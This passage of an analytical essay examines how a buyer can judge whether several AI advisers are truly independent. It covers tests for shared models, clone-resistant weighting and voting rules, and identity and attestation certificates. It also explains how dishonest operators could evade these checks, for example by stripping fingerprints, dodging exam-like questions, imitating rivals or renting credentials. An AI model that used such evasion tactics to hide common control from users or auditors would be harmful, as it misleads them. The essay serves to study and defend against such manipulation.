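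The rest of the conflict probably comes from how closely related the models were. The Hugging Face leaderboard contains many fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so "same architecture" there often means that two models started from the same weights. Ali found something similar, as two pairs of near-duplicates partly explained what remained after accounting for letter preferences. But two models that a company trains separately may share little beyond the name. Kim and colleagues also had more than 60,000 pairs on that leaderboard, enough to detect small effects, while Fortuna and Bertalanič had 105. The effect of a shared company was only 0.022 on Helm, which had fewer home-made versions.

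For the buyer, five brands running on one model is therefore a real warning, and even five models from five developers offer less reassurance than she might expect. In cases between these two, she can learn little from the developer's name.

### Testing for a shared model

An operator can dictate what an adviser says about itself, so an outsider has to compare how the advisers behave. The tests she can run depend on how much access she has.

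Anyone who can question two advisers can check whether they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two models on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Both were wrong on about 22% of all the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they gave different wrong answers on only about four of these. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models. Two Llama models with a known family connection matched on 97%.

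Suppose a tester asks two advisers hard questions until both have got the same 50 wrong, and suspects a shared model if their wrong answers match on at least 48. The table shows how often this rule would raise suspicion, assuming each question is an independent trial.

| Pair of advisers | Share of errors that match | Chance of suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related models | 97% | 81% |
| Average pair on Helm | 60% | almost zero |
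| Unrelated models with high overlap | 85% | 1.4% |
| Unrelated models with very high overlap | 90% | 11% |

The rule works worst for the most accurate models, because unrelated models at that level overlap more and it takes longer to collect 50 shared errors. An operator could also defeat it by making one brand decline questions that look like exam questions.

A provenance test checks whether one model derives from another, using unrelated models as controls because the outputs of good models overlap anyway. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspected parent, the suspected copy and, say, 19 models known to be unrelated to the parent, then counts how often each one's output matches the parent's. If the suspected copy matches most often, the tester concludes that the two are related. An unrelated suspect would have a one in 20 chance of matching best, so this rule would falsely flag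 it 5% of the time. That figure holds only if the controls are as good as the suspect. If they are weaker, the suspect could match best simply because it is accurate. Even a correct result doesn't show which of the two models came first, or whether both derive from a third.

Fingerprinting compares an adviser with a library of known models. The tester collects each model's answers to a fixed set of revealing prompts and trains a program to recognise the differences. The program can only identify models in the library. A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, which may still work after someone fine-tunes the model. But an operator that filters or rewrites the model's output can remove either kind of fingerprint.

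Tieman and Markou compare writing without a library, by using file compression. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is text x followed by text y, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

When two texts share patterns, the compressor can reuse patterns from one to shorten the other, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They also scrambled the characters in every answer and used the scrambled versions to remove the part of the distance that comes only from using the same characters. The remaining distance helped predict which models fail together on ten unrelated sets of questions. The 20% of model pairs with the greatest distance had about half as much shared failure above chance as the 20% with the smallest.

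The method needs only the advisers' text, and it estimates how likely they are to be wrong together, which is what the buyer most needs to know. It does not test whether they run on the same model, and it has no false-alarm rate for that use. The link it relies on is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. An operator's instructions also change the writing, so five personas on one model could look further apart than they are.

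A tester who can query two models directly, without any operator's instructions, can compare their output distributions, or how often each model gives each possible answer. A company could use this to check whether a reseller supplies the model it advertises. The company sends the same prompts to the reseller and the developer many times, with the same settings, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. It then pools the answers, splits them into two groups at random and measures the difference again, doing this 999 times. If the models are identical, the real split is no different from the random ones. The company therefore reports a difference only if the real split's difference is among the 50 largest of the 1,000, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

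The chance of catching a substitution depends on the number of answers. If one model starts its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time and the other 40%, 100 answers from each would reveal the difference about 80% of the time. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the models are the same. The test can also wrongly suggest that finished advisers run on different models, since a chatty persona and one that uses many tables will differ even on the same model.

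The strongest tests for a shared origin need the models' weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models that began separately have unrelated weights, while fine-tuning usually leaves most of the original pattern in place. The units in some parts of a model can change places without affecting what it does, as long as their connections move with them. If two models began separately, the order of the units in one should match the other no better than a random order would. A tester can compare that match with 999 random reorderings. If the original order matches best of all, there is at most a one in 1,000 chance of seeing this with unrelated models. The simple version of the test requires two models with the same architecture. Anyone who wants to hide the copying can also shuffle the units, and the tester then has to find the matching order before comparing. The test can't be used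 on a rented model whose developer keeps the weights secret.

### What a match would tell the buyer

A shared model can be evidence of a shared operator, though not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely unrelated operators are to choose the same model. Suppose four models have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market, and unrelated operators choose among them independently. All five of the buyer's advisers would then run on the same model only 1.3% of the time. If a single operator would always use one model for all its brands, finding the same model behind all five would raise the estimated probability of common control from 10% to about 90%. But if one model has 80% of the market, five unrelated operators would all use it about a third of the time, and the estimate would rise only to 25%. The increase should be even smaller if a price cut or a popular gateway led many operators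 to choose the same model.

Finding five different models is weaker evidence that the advisers are independent, because a single operator can rent all five. An operator that expects customers to test which models its advisers use has a good reason to rent different ones.

Two honest advisers on one model can also have different evidence. One might have repair records from local installers, while the other has read field trials in cold climates. Manrique and colleagues gave their models no internet access, and Fortuna and Bertalanič's models couldn't look anything up either, so those results describe models relying on what they learned in training. Bara's separate memos were valuable even though one model read them all. The two heat-pump advisers might share their model's misunderstanding of how efficiency falls in cold weather, but they can still offer different evidence about which heat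 pumps break down.

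## Counting rules that give copies no extra weight

A buyer who gives up on finding out who runs her advisers or which models they use could still try to count their answers in a way that gives an operator no benefit from adding advisers. Suppose three very different advisers each have a third of the weight, and one recommends the heat pump while the other two advise against it. The operator of the first adviser then adds seven copies of it. In a simple count, the heat pump gets eight votes out of ten. Under a rule that gives copies no extra weight, the eight advisers share the original third, and the heat pump still loses.

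A buyer could merge identical copies, but an operator can easily change the wording. Voting theorists have a similar problem with candidates. Instant-runoff voting guarantees that a party gains nothing by entering perfect clones, meaning candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) shows that such guarantees generally fail when the clones are only approximate, although they often hold in real elections. A rule for advisers therefore has to treat similarity as a matter of degree.

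### Weights based on distance

*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind for news feeds, where a campaign may post thousands of versions of one claim. A post's weight is its chance of appearing in a user's feed. The rule requires only a distance between each pair of items, so it also works for advisers. Whoever applies the rule chooses how to measure that distance, for example by comparing the advisers' wording, sources or past answers.

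They require the weights, which always add up to one, to have five properties:

- Every adviser has some weight.
- Advisers in symmetrical positions have equal weight.
- Advisers that are nearly identical have nearly equal weight.
- A small change in the advisers changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding near-copies of one adviser hardly affects advisers that are at least a distance α (alpha) away from it.

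One might also want near-copies to have exactly the same combined weight as the adviser they imitate. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) shows that this conflicts with the third property. With one unrelated adviser and three near-copies, the near-copies share half the weight. If the three are equally far apart, each has a sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as copies of each other and have an eighth each, while the third has a quarter. All three can be almost identical in both cases, so tiny differences would decide whether one has twice the weight of another.

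The 2026 paper builds its weights in three steps. First, choose a radius r and link any two advisers whose distance is at most r. Second, put linked advisers in the same class if they have exactly the same links to everyone else. Each class has an equal share of the weight, and its members divide that share equally. Third, repeat this for every radius from 0 to α and average the results. In the simplest version, where all radii count equally, an adviser's weight is

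the average, over r from 0 to α, of 1 / (number of classes × size of the adviser's class)

In the opening example, let α be 1 and suppose the two honest advisers are at least a distance 1 from everyone else, while the operator's eight advisers are all a distance d from one another. At any radius below d, there are ten classes and the operator has 8/10 of the weight. At larger radii, up to 1, its advisers form one of three classes and have a third of the weight. Its average share is 0.8d + (1 − d)/3.

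| Distance between the operator's advisers | Operator's share with 8 advisers | Operator's share with 1,000 advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.427 | 0.466 |
| 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.666 |
| 1 or more | 0.800 | 0.998 |

At a distance of 0.2, the operator gains little by going from eight advisers to 1,000, and much more by making the eight look more different from one another.

Berriaud and colleagues prove a general limit on a campaign's share that doesn't depend on the number of copies. If there were n items before the attack and all copies are within a distance ρ of the original, the share is at most the weight that everything within α of the original had before the attack, plus 2n²ρ/α. This limit is very loose. With three advisers it is 1/3 + 18ρ/α, which exceeds 1 once ρ is more than about 4% of α. For the second row of the table it gives 3.9, although the true share never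 exceeds 0.467. But in their simulations, weighting reduced the campaign's share substantially. When an attacker added 20 variants of one post to a made-up feed of 26 posts, the campaign had nearly half of the unweighted feed. After weighting, it had about as much as a few independent posts.

These weights would not have helped the buyer with her original five yeses. They set how much each adviser counts relative to the others, so they can change the result only when advisers disagree. When all five say yes, yes gets 100% of the weight however it is divided. To know how confident to be, she would still need the effective number of advisers.

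### When one adviser leaves

Suppose there are six advisers and a single radius. A is linked to B, and B is linked to C, but A and C are too far apart to be linked. D, E and F have no links. Each adviser is in its own class and has 1/6 of the weight. If C shuts down, A and B have only each other as neighbours, so they become one of four classes and split its 1/4 of the weight. A's weight falls from 1/6 to 1/8, although A hasn't changed and has one fewer competitor.

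This happens because C was what distinguished A from B. Without C, they look like copies of each other.

Berriaud and colleagues prove that every rule based on such links has this defect in some cases, if it treats symmetrical advisers equally and protects distant advisers from copying. Those two requirements alone give A and B 1/8 each once C has left. By symmetry, B and C would have 1/8 each if A left. If B left, the other five would be unconnected and have 1/5 each. If a departure could never lower anyone else's weight, then with all six present, A, B and C could have at most 1/8 each, and D, E and F at most 1/5 each. The total would be at most 39/40, but the weights have to add up to 1.

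An operator running A and B in the same example could add C to raise its combined share from a quarter to a half at that radius. Averaging over all radii reduces the gain but doesn't remove it. If B is α/2 from both A and C, and A and C are α apart, the operator's share still rises from 0.325 to 0.5.

The defect also makes the weights harder to explain. Removing a similar rival could lower an adviser's weight, so the rival's presence may not explain why that weight is low. Berriaud and colleagues instead considered removing the link between two advisers, as if they had become less alike. They wanted both advisers to gain weight in the same proportion, and nearby advisers to lose at least as large a proportion of their weight as distant ones. No rule can guarantee both conditions if it also protects all advisers except the copied adviser's immediate neighbours from the effects of copying.

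They add one more copy of an adviser and see who loses weight. This gives consistent explanations, but if the rule must also show that closer neighbours share more, copying has to affect advisers up to two links away rather than one. The 2025 method, which assigns weights by dividing up the space around each adviser, never lowers anyone's weight when another adviser leaves. But it requires advisers to be points in ordinary geometric space, and its exact weights are hard to calculate.

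### Voting when names are free

A rule that uses only the votes, with no distances, has to limit the votes' influence far more. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by voting again under another name. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every such rule that also treats all options alike and never makes a voter worse off for voting. Each of these rules picks an option at random with some fixed probability, which can be zero. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that one wins, and if not, a coin flip decides between them.

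With two options, the buyer's best rule is to follow a unanimous vote and flip a coin otherwise. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, point out that even a 100–1 vote would then be decided by a coin flip. A 1–1 tie has to give each side a 50% chance, so if a 2–1 vote for yes gave yes a better chance, the yes voter in a tie would add a second name. A 2–1 vote must therefore also be a coin flip, and the same argument applies to 3–1 and so on up to 100–1.

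With more than two options, the rule can fail to choose the one that every adviser thinks is best. If all the advisers agree on one of ten heat pumps, the rule chooses it only when the random pair includes it, which happens in 9 of the 45 possible pairs, or 20% of the time.

Under such a rule, an operator with a thousand advisers has no more influence than an operator with one, so adding more is useless. But a single adviser can still do harm. If four honest advisers warn the buyer against a bad heat pump and the seller's only adviser recommends it, she has a 50% chance of buying it.

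### A price for each name

Wagman and Conitzer then assume that each vote after a person's first costs c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to that person. The best false-name-proof rule for two options still follows a unanimous vote. Otherwise, when a votes favour the leading option and b the other, it chooses the leading one with probability

min(1, 1/2 + c(a − b))

Each extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, the cost of casting it, so an extra vote is never worth more than it costs. If c is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of four votes guarantees a win. Wagman and Conitzer prove that as the number of voters grows, the probability that this rule picks the true majority's choice approaches 1, because large elections rarely end with a lead too small to guarantee a win.

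The result changes if people can share the cost of false votes. Suppose four people are tied 2–2 and a false vote costs c = 0.15. If the two people on one side each buy an extra vote, their chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so each pays 0.15 and gains 0.3. To prevent this, the rule has to give each further vote less weight as the group that could pay for it grows. The table compares the chances that the leading option wins.

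| Vote | Names are free | Names cost 0.15 | Names cost 0.15 and groups can share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.575 |
| 4–1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.775 |
| 100–1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 200–100 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.604 |

When groups can share costs, having more voters no longer guarantees a good result. If c is 0.1 and between a third and two-thirds of people prefer each option, the best rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in very large elections. Groups have shared such costs in practice, as the broadband coalition did in the net neutrality case.

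The price also has to be high compared with what the operator stands to gain. Suppose a convincing adviser brand costs €5,000 to set up, the commission on a heat pump is €500, and 1,000 customers consult the brand. The brand then costs €5 per customer, so c is 0.01, and a vote of 4–1 gives the leading option only a 53% chance. For 4–1 to be decisive, c would have to be at least a sixth, which here means a brand cost of about €83 per customer.

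An operator may also pay less than the official price. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) studies resources that can support several identities, such as a phone number that verifies several accounts. Using published prices, it finds that estimates based on one number per account overstate the cost of fake accounts by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. If c were 0.035 but the buyer used the rule for 0.15, each false vote could be worth about four times what it cost. Wagman and Conitzer's rule is safe as long as c is no higher than the lowest price anyone pays, so the buyer should choose a low estimate of c, although a lower c brings the result closer to a coin flip.

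Raising the price of an identity can hurt honest advisers more than dishonest ones, because an honest company pays the full price for one adviser while a dishonest operator spreads it over many. Maleki and colleagues therefore favour limiting how many identities one resource can support, where possible. Certification can also make identities costly or unique.

### Honest advisers who agree

Distance-based weights don't require a price, but they give less weight to independent advisers who honestly agree. Suppose three independent advisers recommend the heat pump for the same sound reasons and in similar words, while two others advise against it for different reasons. If each adviser is 70% accurate, the buyer should conclude that the heat pump has a 0.70 probability of being good. If she counts the three similar advisers as one, she has one yes against two noes, and the probability falls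 to 0.30.

Berriaud and colleagues accept this drawback. Their simulated feed included six similar posts from independent users, and the weighting reduced the influence of those posts too. They argue that any defence based on distance will penalise a genuine grassroots movement if its posts look the same as a coordinated campaign's. They say existing algorithms are mostly designed to measure support faithfully, and they use their method to explore the opposite priority.

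Measuring the distance between advisers by their shared mistakes would penalise accurate advisers less than measuring it by their agreement. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) tests a related approach on AI judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models. The approach gives more weight to competent judges and less to those that behave too much like the rest of the panel.

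The buyer has too few answers to do this herself, and the evidence from AI judges suggests that reweighting has limited value. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. In each of the three pairs with the most correlated errors, the judges came from different model families. One method designed to correct for correlation did better than a majority vote on one benchmark but worse on another. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the best voting method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does, so the average correlation isn't enough to choose one.

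### Operators who imitate difference

An operator can also make its advisers look unrelated. In the earlier table, eight advisers had 80% of the weight once they were at least α apart, the same share they would have with no rule. If the buyer measures distance by wording, making them look that far apart takes almost no effort, as Bara's experiment with reworded explanations showed. The buyer could increase α, but then more of the honest advisers would count as copies of one another.

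Berriaud and colleagues reply that a campaign may lose its effect if its messages become too different. A defender can decide how much messages can differ while still supporting the same claim, and set α accordingly. This is reasonable for a campaign that repeats one story, but less convincing for advice, because five advisers can give the buyer five unrelated reasons to buy the heat pump. Judging by Harkins and Petty's experiments, that variety could even make the advisers more persuasive.

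An operator could also imitate its rivals. In the opening example, suppose it makes seven advisers that closely resemble one of the two honest ones but recommend the heat pump. If the distance only measures style or sources, the honest adviser shares its third of the weight with them and keeps just 1/24. The operator has its own third plus 7/24, or 62.5%, and the heat pump wins. To prevent this, the distance has to treat advisers with opposite recommendations as unrelated, however similar they are in other ways. The lookalikes would then form their own group. But the operator would still have two of the four groups, and therefore half the weight, unless the buyer could tell that both groups came from the same operator.

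## Proposals to certify who runs an AI adviser and on which model

A certificate could show the buyer when one operator runs several advisers that look unrelated. The technical term is attestation, which means a signed statement about who runs a system or which model it uses. The issuer signs the statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true.

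Existing proposals would tie an adviser to its operator, a unique human, a model or a track record. In each case, the buyer's phone or a comparison app would check the link for her.

### The operator

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one chat session. The ID contains a unique identifier and can include other information, such as the system's safety documentation, its past incidents and the name of the company running it. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up the aircraft's maintenance history.

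In the basic version described by Chan and colleagues, the company that runs the system creates and signs the ID. The recipient's software checks that the company signed the ID, that nobody has altered it, and that it belongs to this session and was not copied from another. Existing technology can largely do this. For example, C2PA, a standard for recording where digital content came from, can bind an ID to an adviser's output. The recipient also has to trust the company that created the ID. Chan and colleagues do not address in their paper whether the company can be trusted or whether the information in the ID is accurate.

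Those questions matter most to the buyer, since an operator can create five genuine IDs for its five brands. Chan and colleagues suggest linking each ID to the instance that created it. In one of their examples, an agent sets up others to make scam phone calls, and investigators follow the links back to the first agent and its user. But the operator can start each brand separately, leaving no link to follow. If the brands rent their models, an ID might also name only the company that supplies the model, not the one that wrote the adviser's instructions. The paper leaves such chains of companies to future work.

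*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the person or company responsible. It describes "identity binding", which means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to its driver. The paper lists Sybil attacks among the harms that anonymity makes possible.

A more detailed scheme comes from South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It extends OpenID Connect, a protocol that many websites use to let people sign in with an existing account. It has four steps:

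1. The person behind the agent logs in to an identity provider, which signs a token (a small data file) with information about that person.
2. The person registers the agent, which has its own token describing, for instance, its abilities and limits.
3. The person signs a delegation token. This refers to the first two tokens and states what the agent may do and for how long.
4. A service that deals with the agent checks the signatures and confirms that the delegation token refers to a valid person and a valid agent.

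The scheme is for agents that act on someone's behalf, such as one that books flights. In the buyer's case, the operator would sign the delegation token and her comparison app would check it, so the app could detect if two brands had the same operator. But South and colleagues allow the person's identity to rest on as little as an email account, and one operator can open five accounts and appear to be five people.

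All three papers describe proposals, although the last builds on protocols already in wide use. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, no technical standard covers the full process of delegating authority to an agent. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure their recommended controls depend on.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards on 17 February 2026 (Mondaq, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*). In a concept paper that month, NIST asked what information should define an agent's identity and how to issue and revoke its credentials (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). After more than 600 responses, it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth,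 2026). Under these principles, people should be able to trace an agent to whoever launched it, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST accepts that current standards don't fully meet every principle (Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). A practical guide is still to come.

The project may not cover the buyer's advisers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* notes that the project excludes systems that consist only of a language model, as well as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. Many advisers are systems of these kinds. An adviser that could also order the heat pump would fit the project better.

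### A unique human

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that is harder to collect than email accounts, because each issuer gives a person only one. The issuer, which could be a government, first checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. It might use a passport or tax number for this. The person's phone then stores the credential.

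When a website asks, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that the person has a valid credential and, if the website needs to know, hasn't used it there before. The proof reveals nothing else, so the website can limit each person to one account without learning who anyone is.

A person could also use the credential to vouch for an AI agent. Adler and colleagues suggest that this could reveal when several agents have the same person behind them, without naming that person. Their example is an auction where a seller invents bidders to drive up the price. If every bidder needed a credential, the site could see that several belonged to one person.

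This would help the buyer less because each credential is tied to a person, not a company. If the company behind the five brands has five employees, each can use their own credential to vouch for a different brand. The buyer would learn that five different people vouched for the brands, but not that they all work for the same company.

Adler and colleagues present the general idea of personhood credentials without endorsing a particular design. They don't assess whether existing related systems, such as Worldcoin, BrightID and British Columbia's Person Credential, meet the paper's requirements. South and colleagues suggest combining personhood credentials with their delegation tokens. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a working prototype that uses biometrics and a blockchain (a shared public record that is very hard to alter) to tie an operator to the exact program an agent runs.

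### The model

A certificate can name a model. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposed extension of the sign-in protocol, includes a sample token for an email assistant. One field lists the model as GPT-4 and another lists the provider as OpenAI. Whoever fills in those fields could be wrong or lying, so the sample also has room for separate attestation evidence.

That evidence could come from hardware. Some processors contain a secret key that the computer's owner can't read. The processor loads the adviser's software and model into a protected area and calculates their hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. It then uses the key to sign the hash together with a random number the buyer's app has just sent, so the operator can't reuse an old reply. The app checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with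 the one the developer published. The developer can still keep the weights secret, because nobody can work them out from the hash.

Two advisers with the same model hash run the same model. Different hashes are much weaker evidence that the models differ in practice, since light fine-tuning changes the hash completely but may leave the model's mistakes almost the same. When the hashes differ, comparing the advisers' answers would be a better test.

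The operator's instructions matter more to the buyer than the model does. If the hash covers only the model, an adviser instructed to recommend the heat pump will pass the check. If it covers the instructions too, the buyer still can't read them, but an auditor could examine them and certify that they don't favour any product. The hash would then show that the adviser still uses the instructions the auditor saw.

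A cryptographic proof can replace the trusted chip. *Binding Agent ID* uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and proves that the result came from that exact program. Such proofs generally take far more computation than running the program, which is a serious obstacle for large models. If the adviser's program contacts a rented model over the internet, the proof also doesn't show which model answered. Hardware attestation is closer to everyday use because processors that can attest to their software are already on sale.

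### A track record

ERC-8004, first published in August 2025, is a draft standard for using the Ethereum blockchain to keep public records about AI agents. It defines three registries. An operator enters an agent in the identity registry, which gives it a number and a link to a description. Customers post ratings in the reputation registry, and independent checkers post test results in the validation registry. A buyer could look up an adviser's number and read its ratings and test results.

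The standard acknowledges that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents. It makes ratings public and puts them in a common format so that others can build reputation systems that filter out reviewers they don't trust. But this replaces the problem of working out how many advisers are independent with the same problem for reviewers. One operator could register five advisers from five accounts and use a hundred more accounts to rate them. Reviewers who praised only those five advisers would look suspicious, but a careful operator would have them rate other agents too.

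Honest ratings have limits as well. An operator could give good advice about kettles for two years and lie only about heat pumps, on which it earns a larger commission.

### Five advisers with certificates

Suppose the buyer finds five new advisers, A to E, that all recommend the heat pump. Each has accurate certificates for its operator, developer and model. The schemes above cover evidence in less detail, so suppose each operator also signs a list of the documents its adviser used.

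| Adviser | Operator | Developer | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alder | P | P1 | Manufacturer's test sheet |
| B | Birch | P | P1 | Field trial |
| C | Cedar | Q | Q1 | Manufacturer's test sheet |
| D | Alder | Q | Q2 | Repair records |
| E | Elm | R | R1 | Field trial |

She could pick one column and count each different entry in it as one adviser. The next table shows what she would then believe, again assuming even prior odds and advisers who are right 70% of the time.

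| Column | Advisers counted | Probability that the heat pump is good | What the column cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 4 | 0.967 | Shared models and evidence |
| Developer | 3 | 0.927 | Common control and shared evidence |
| Model | 4 | 0.967 | Common control and shared evidence |
| Evidence | 3 | 0.927 | Common control and shared models |
| All four | 2 | 0.845 | Connections that nobody recorded |

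The panel looks more independent in any single column than in all four together. Adviser A shares its model with B, its test sheet with C and its operator with D. B and E used the same field trial, and C and D have the same developer. Any three advisers therefore include two that share something.

Several pairs, such as A and E or B and C, share nothing. The buyer should prefer B and C because neither belongs to Alder, the only company she knows can control two of the answers.

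Counting only two advisers is cautious, since the others may still add information. C and D run different models but have the same developer, and evidence is mixed on whether sharing a developer makes their mistakes more alike. If she ignores the shared developer, C, D and E count as three advisers and her probability is 0.927. As in Bara's tests, knowing that two advisers read the same document doesn't show how much their reports overlap.

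### How an operator could get around the certificates

The operator column's usefulness depends on how well the issuer researches ownership. If the heat-pump seller secretly owns Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm, the certificates can correctly name four registered companies without revealing their common owner. To prevent this, the issuer would have to find out who controls each company and treat a parent and its subsidiaries as one, as the US Supreme Court did in the Copperweld case. Even that check could fail if a shell company's owner on paper is a hired stranger. The model certificates would still show that advisers A and B run on the same model, but that is weak evidence of a shared owner if the model is popular.

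Personhood credentials would force the seller to find a different person for each brand, but it could pay people to lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to bots. They recommend that credentials expire or require regular checks, and that websites limit how many accounts each credential can verify. On a social network, someone who lends out a credential may lose the chance to have a verified account of their own. But hardly anyone needs to run an AI adviser, so most people would lose nothing by lending a credential to verify one. If four people charged €500 each, the seller could recover the €2,000 from the commission on four heat pumps.

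Chan and colleagues see the same weakness in their proposed IDs, although they think some owners may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation. That risk would deter an established business more than a stranger who needs the money.

Model certificates don't reveal that one operator runs several brands if it rents a different model for each. To rule that out, a buyer would need accurate ownership certificates or an auditor's statement about the instructions given to the models.

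An operator can also list a field trial as evidence when its adviser never read it. The operator's signature proves only who made the claim, which could help a regulator punish the operator later. Attested software could record every document it loads, but an adviser might load the whole field trial and still follow an instruction to recommend the heat pump whatever the trial found.

Some certifiers are unreliable. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often failed to check them. Websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. Adler and colleagues expect voluntary certificates to be informative, because honest operators have good reason to get one and people will wonder why the others haven't. But certificates are informative only if they are harder for dishonest operators to get.

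The difference could be large for the buyer, whose 10% suspicion that one operator dictates all five answers left her at 0.711 after five yeses. Suppose 50% of independent panels are certified and 80% of dictated ones are, because their operators are keen to look respectable. Seeing the certificates should then raise her suspicion to 15%, and five yeses would bring her only to 0.657. If instead 80% of independent panels and 20% of dictated ones are certified, her suspicion falls to 2.7% and five yeses bring her to 0.866.

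### Privacy

Chan and colleagues warn that tying agents to legal identities could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. The identity data could also leak. Each session ID belongs to a particular user's conversation, so companies could record these IDs to track people online, as they do with cookies, and governments could force the companies that run AI systems to name their users.

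One proposed safeguard is a trusted intermediary that keeps the operator's identity secret unless someone has a good reason to see it, as internet providers do with customers' details. South and colleagues also discuss verifiable credentials, a web standard that lets people reveal only the facts a service needs. These credentials would avoid relying on a single identity provider that could log every use, but they need more work before they can match existing sign-in systems at scale.

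The privacy objection is weaker for a company that sells heat-pump advice than for a dissident running an anonymous account. The buyer also doesn't need an ID for her own session, because a certificate for the adviser as a product would show who runs it without recording her questions.

Some operators may still have good reasons to stay anonymous, and personhood credentials offer them strong protection. A person has a different pseudonym on each website, and nobody can use the credential to connect those pseudonyms, even if the websites and the issuer work together. This would also protect a dishonest operator who vouched for five brands on five separate websites, because the five pseudonyms would look unrelated.

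The buyer's comparison app could solve this by making all five advisers register in one place. One way to prove that they have different owners without naming them works as follows:

1. The app chooses a label for the panel, such as "heat pumps, November", and sends it to all five operators.
2. Each operator's device calculates a tag, t = F(k, label), where k is a secret number in the operator's credential and F is a function whose output looks random.
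3. The device sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that k belongs to a valid credential and that it calculated the tag correctly.
4. The app checks the five proofs and compares the tags.

One credential always gives the same tag for the same label, so two matching tags come from the same owner. Five different tags mean five credentials, and they give the app no other information about who holds them. A new label next month would produce new tags that nobody could connect with the old ones.

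The proof has the same gaps as the credentials it relies on. A company that used five employees' credentials, or rented five, would also get five tags. To count companies, an issuer would have to give one credential to each ultimate owner, which goes beyond what Adler and colleagues propose and brings back the problem of shell companies.

### Exclusion and central power

According to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, about 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. If websites required personhood credentials based on government documents, many of these people could lose access. Others might also dismiss what people without a credential say, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics.

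Adler and colleagues reply that credentials need not depend on government documents and could even give some people their first usable digital identity. They say exclusion is less likely if websites require the credential only for extra features. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend that AI systems without an ID still have access to services. For people who run their own models, they suggest something like Let's Encrypt, which automated getting security certificates for websites. The buyer could likewise keep listening to uncertified advisers without treating their agreement as independent.

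The objection about central power is harder to answer. Douceur argued that a large network needs a central authority to prevent Sybil attacks. Such an authority could refuse credentials to people it dislikes, or secretly issue extra ones and launch a Sybil attack of its own. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, open-source software and storing as little personal data as possible. They also want several competing issuers, so that no single one can dictate terms.

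But each additional issuer lets each person get another credential. With five issuers, one person could honestly obtain five credentials and use them to vouch for five advisers. The buyer can prevent this by accepting credentials from only one issuer, but that issuer then decides which advisers she can count.
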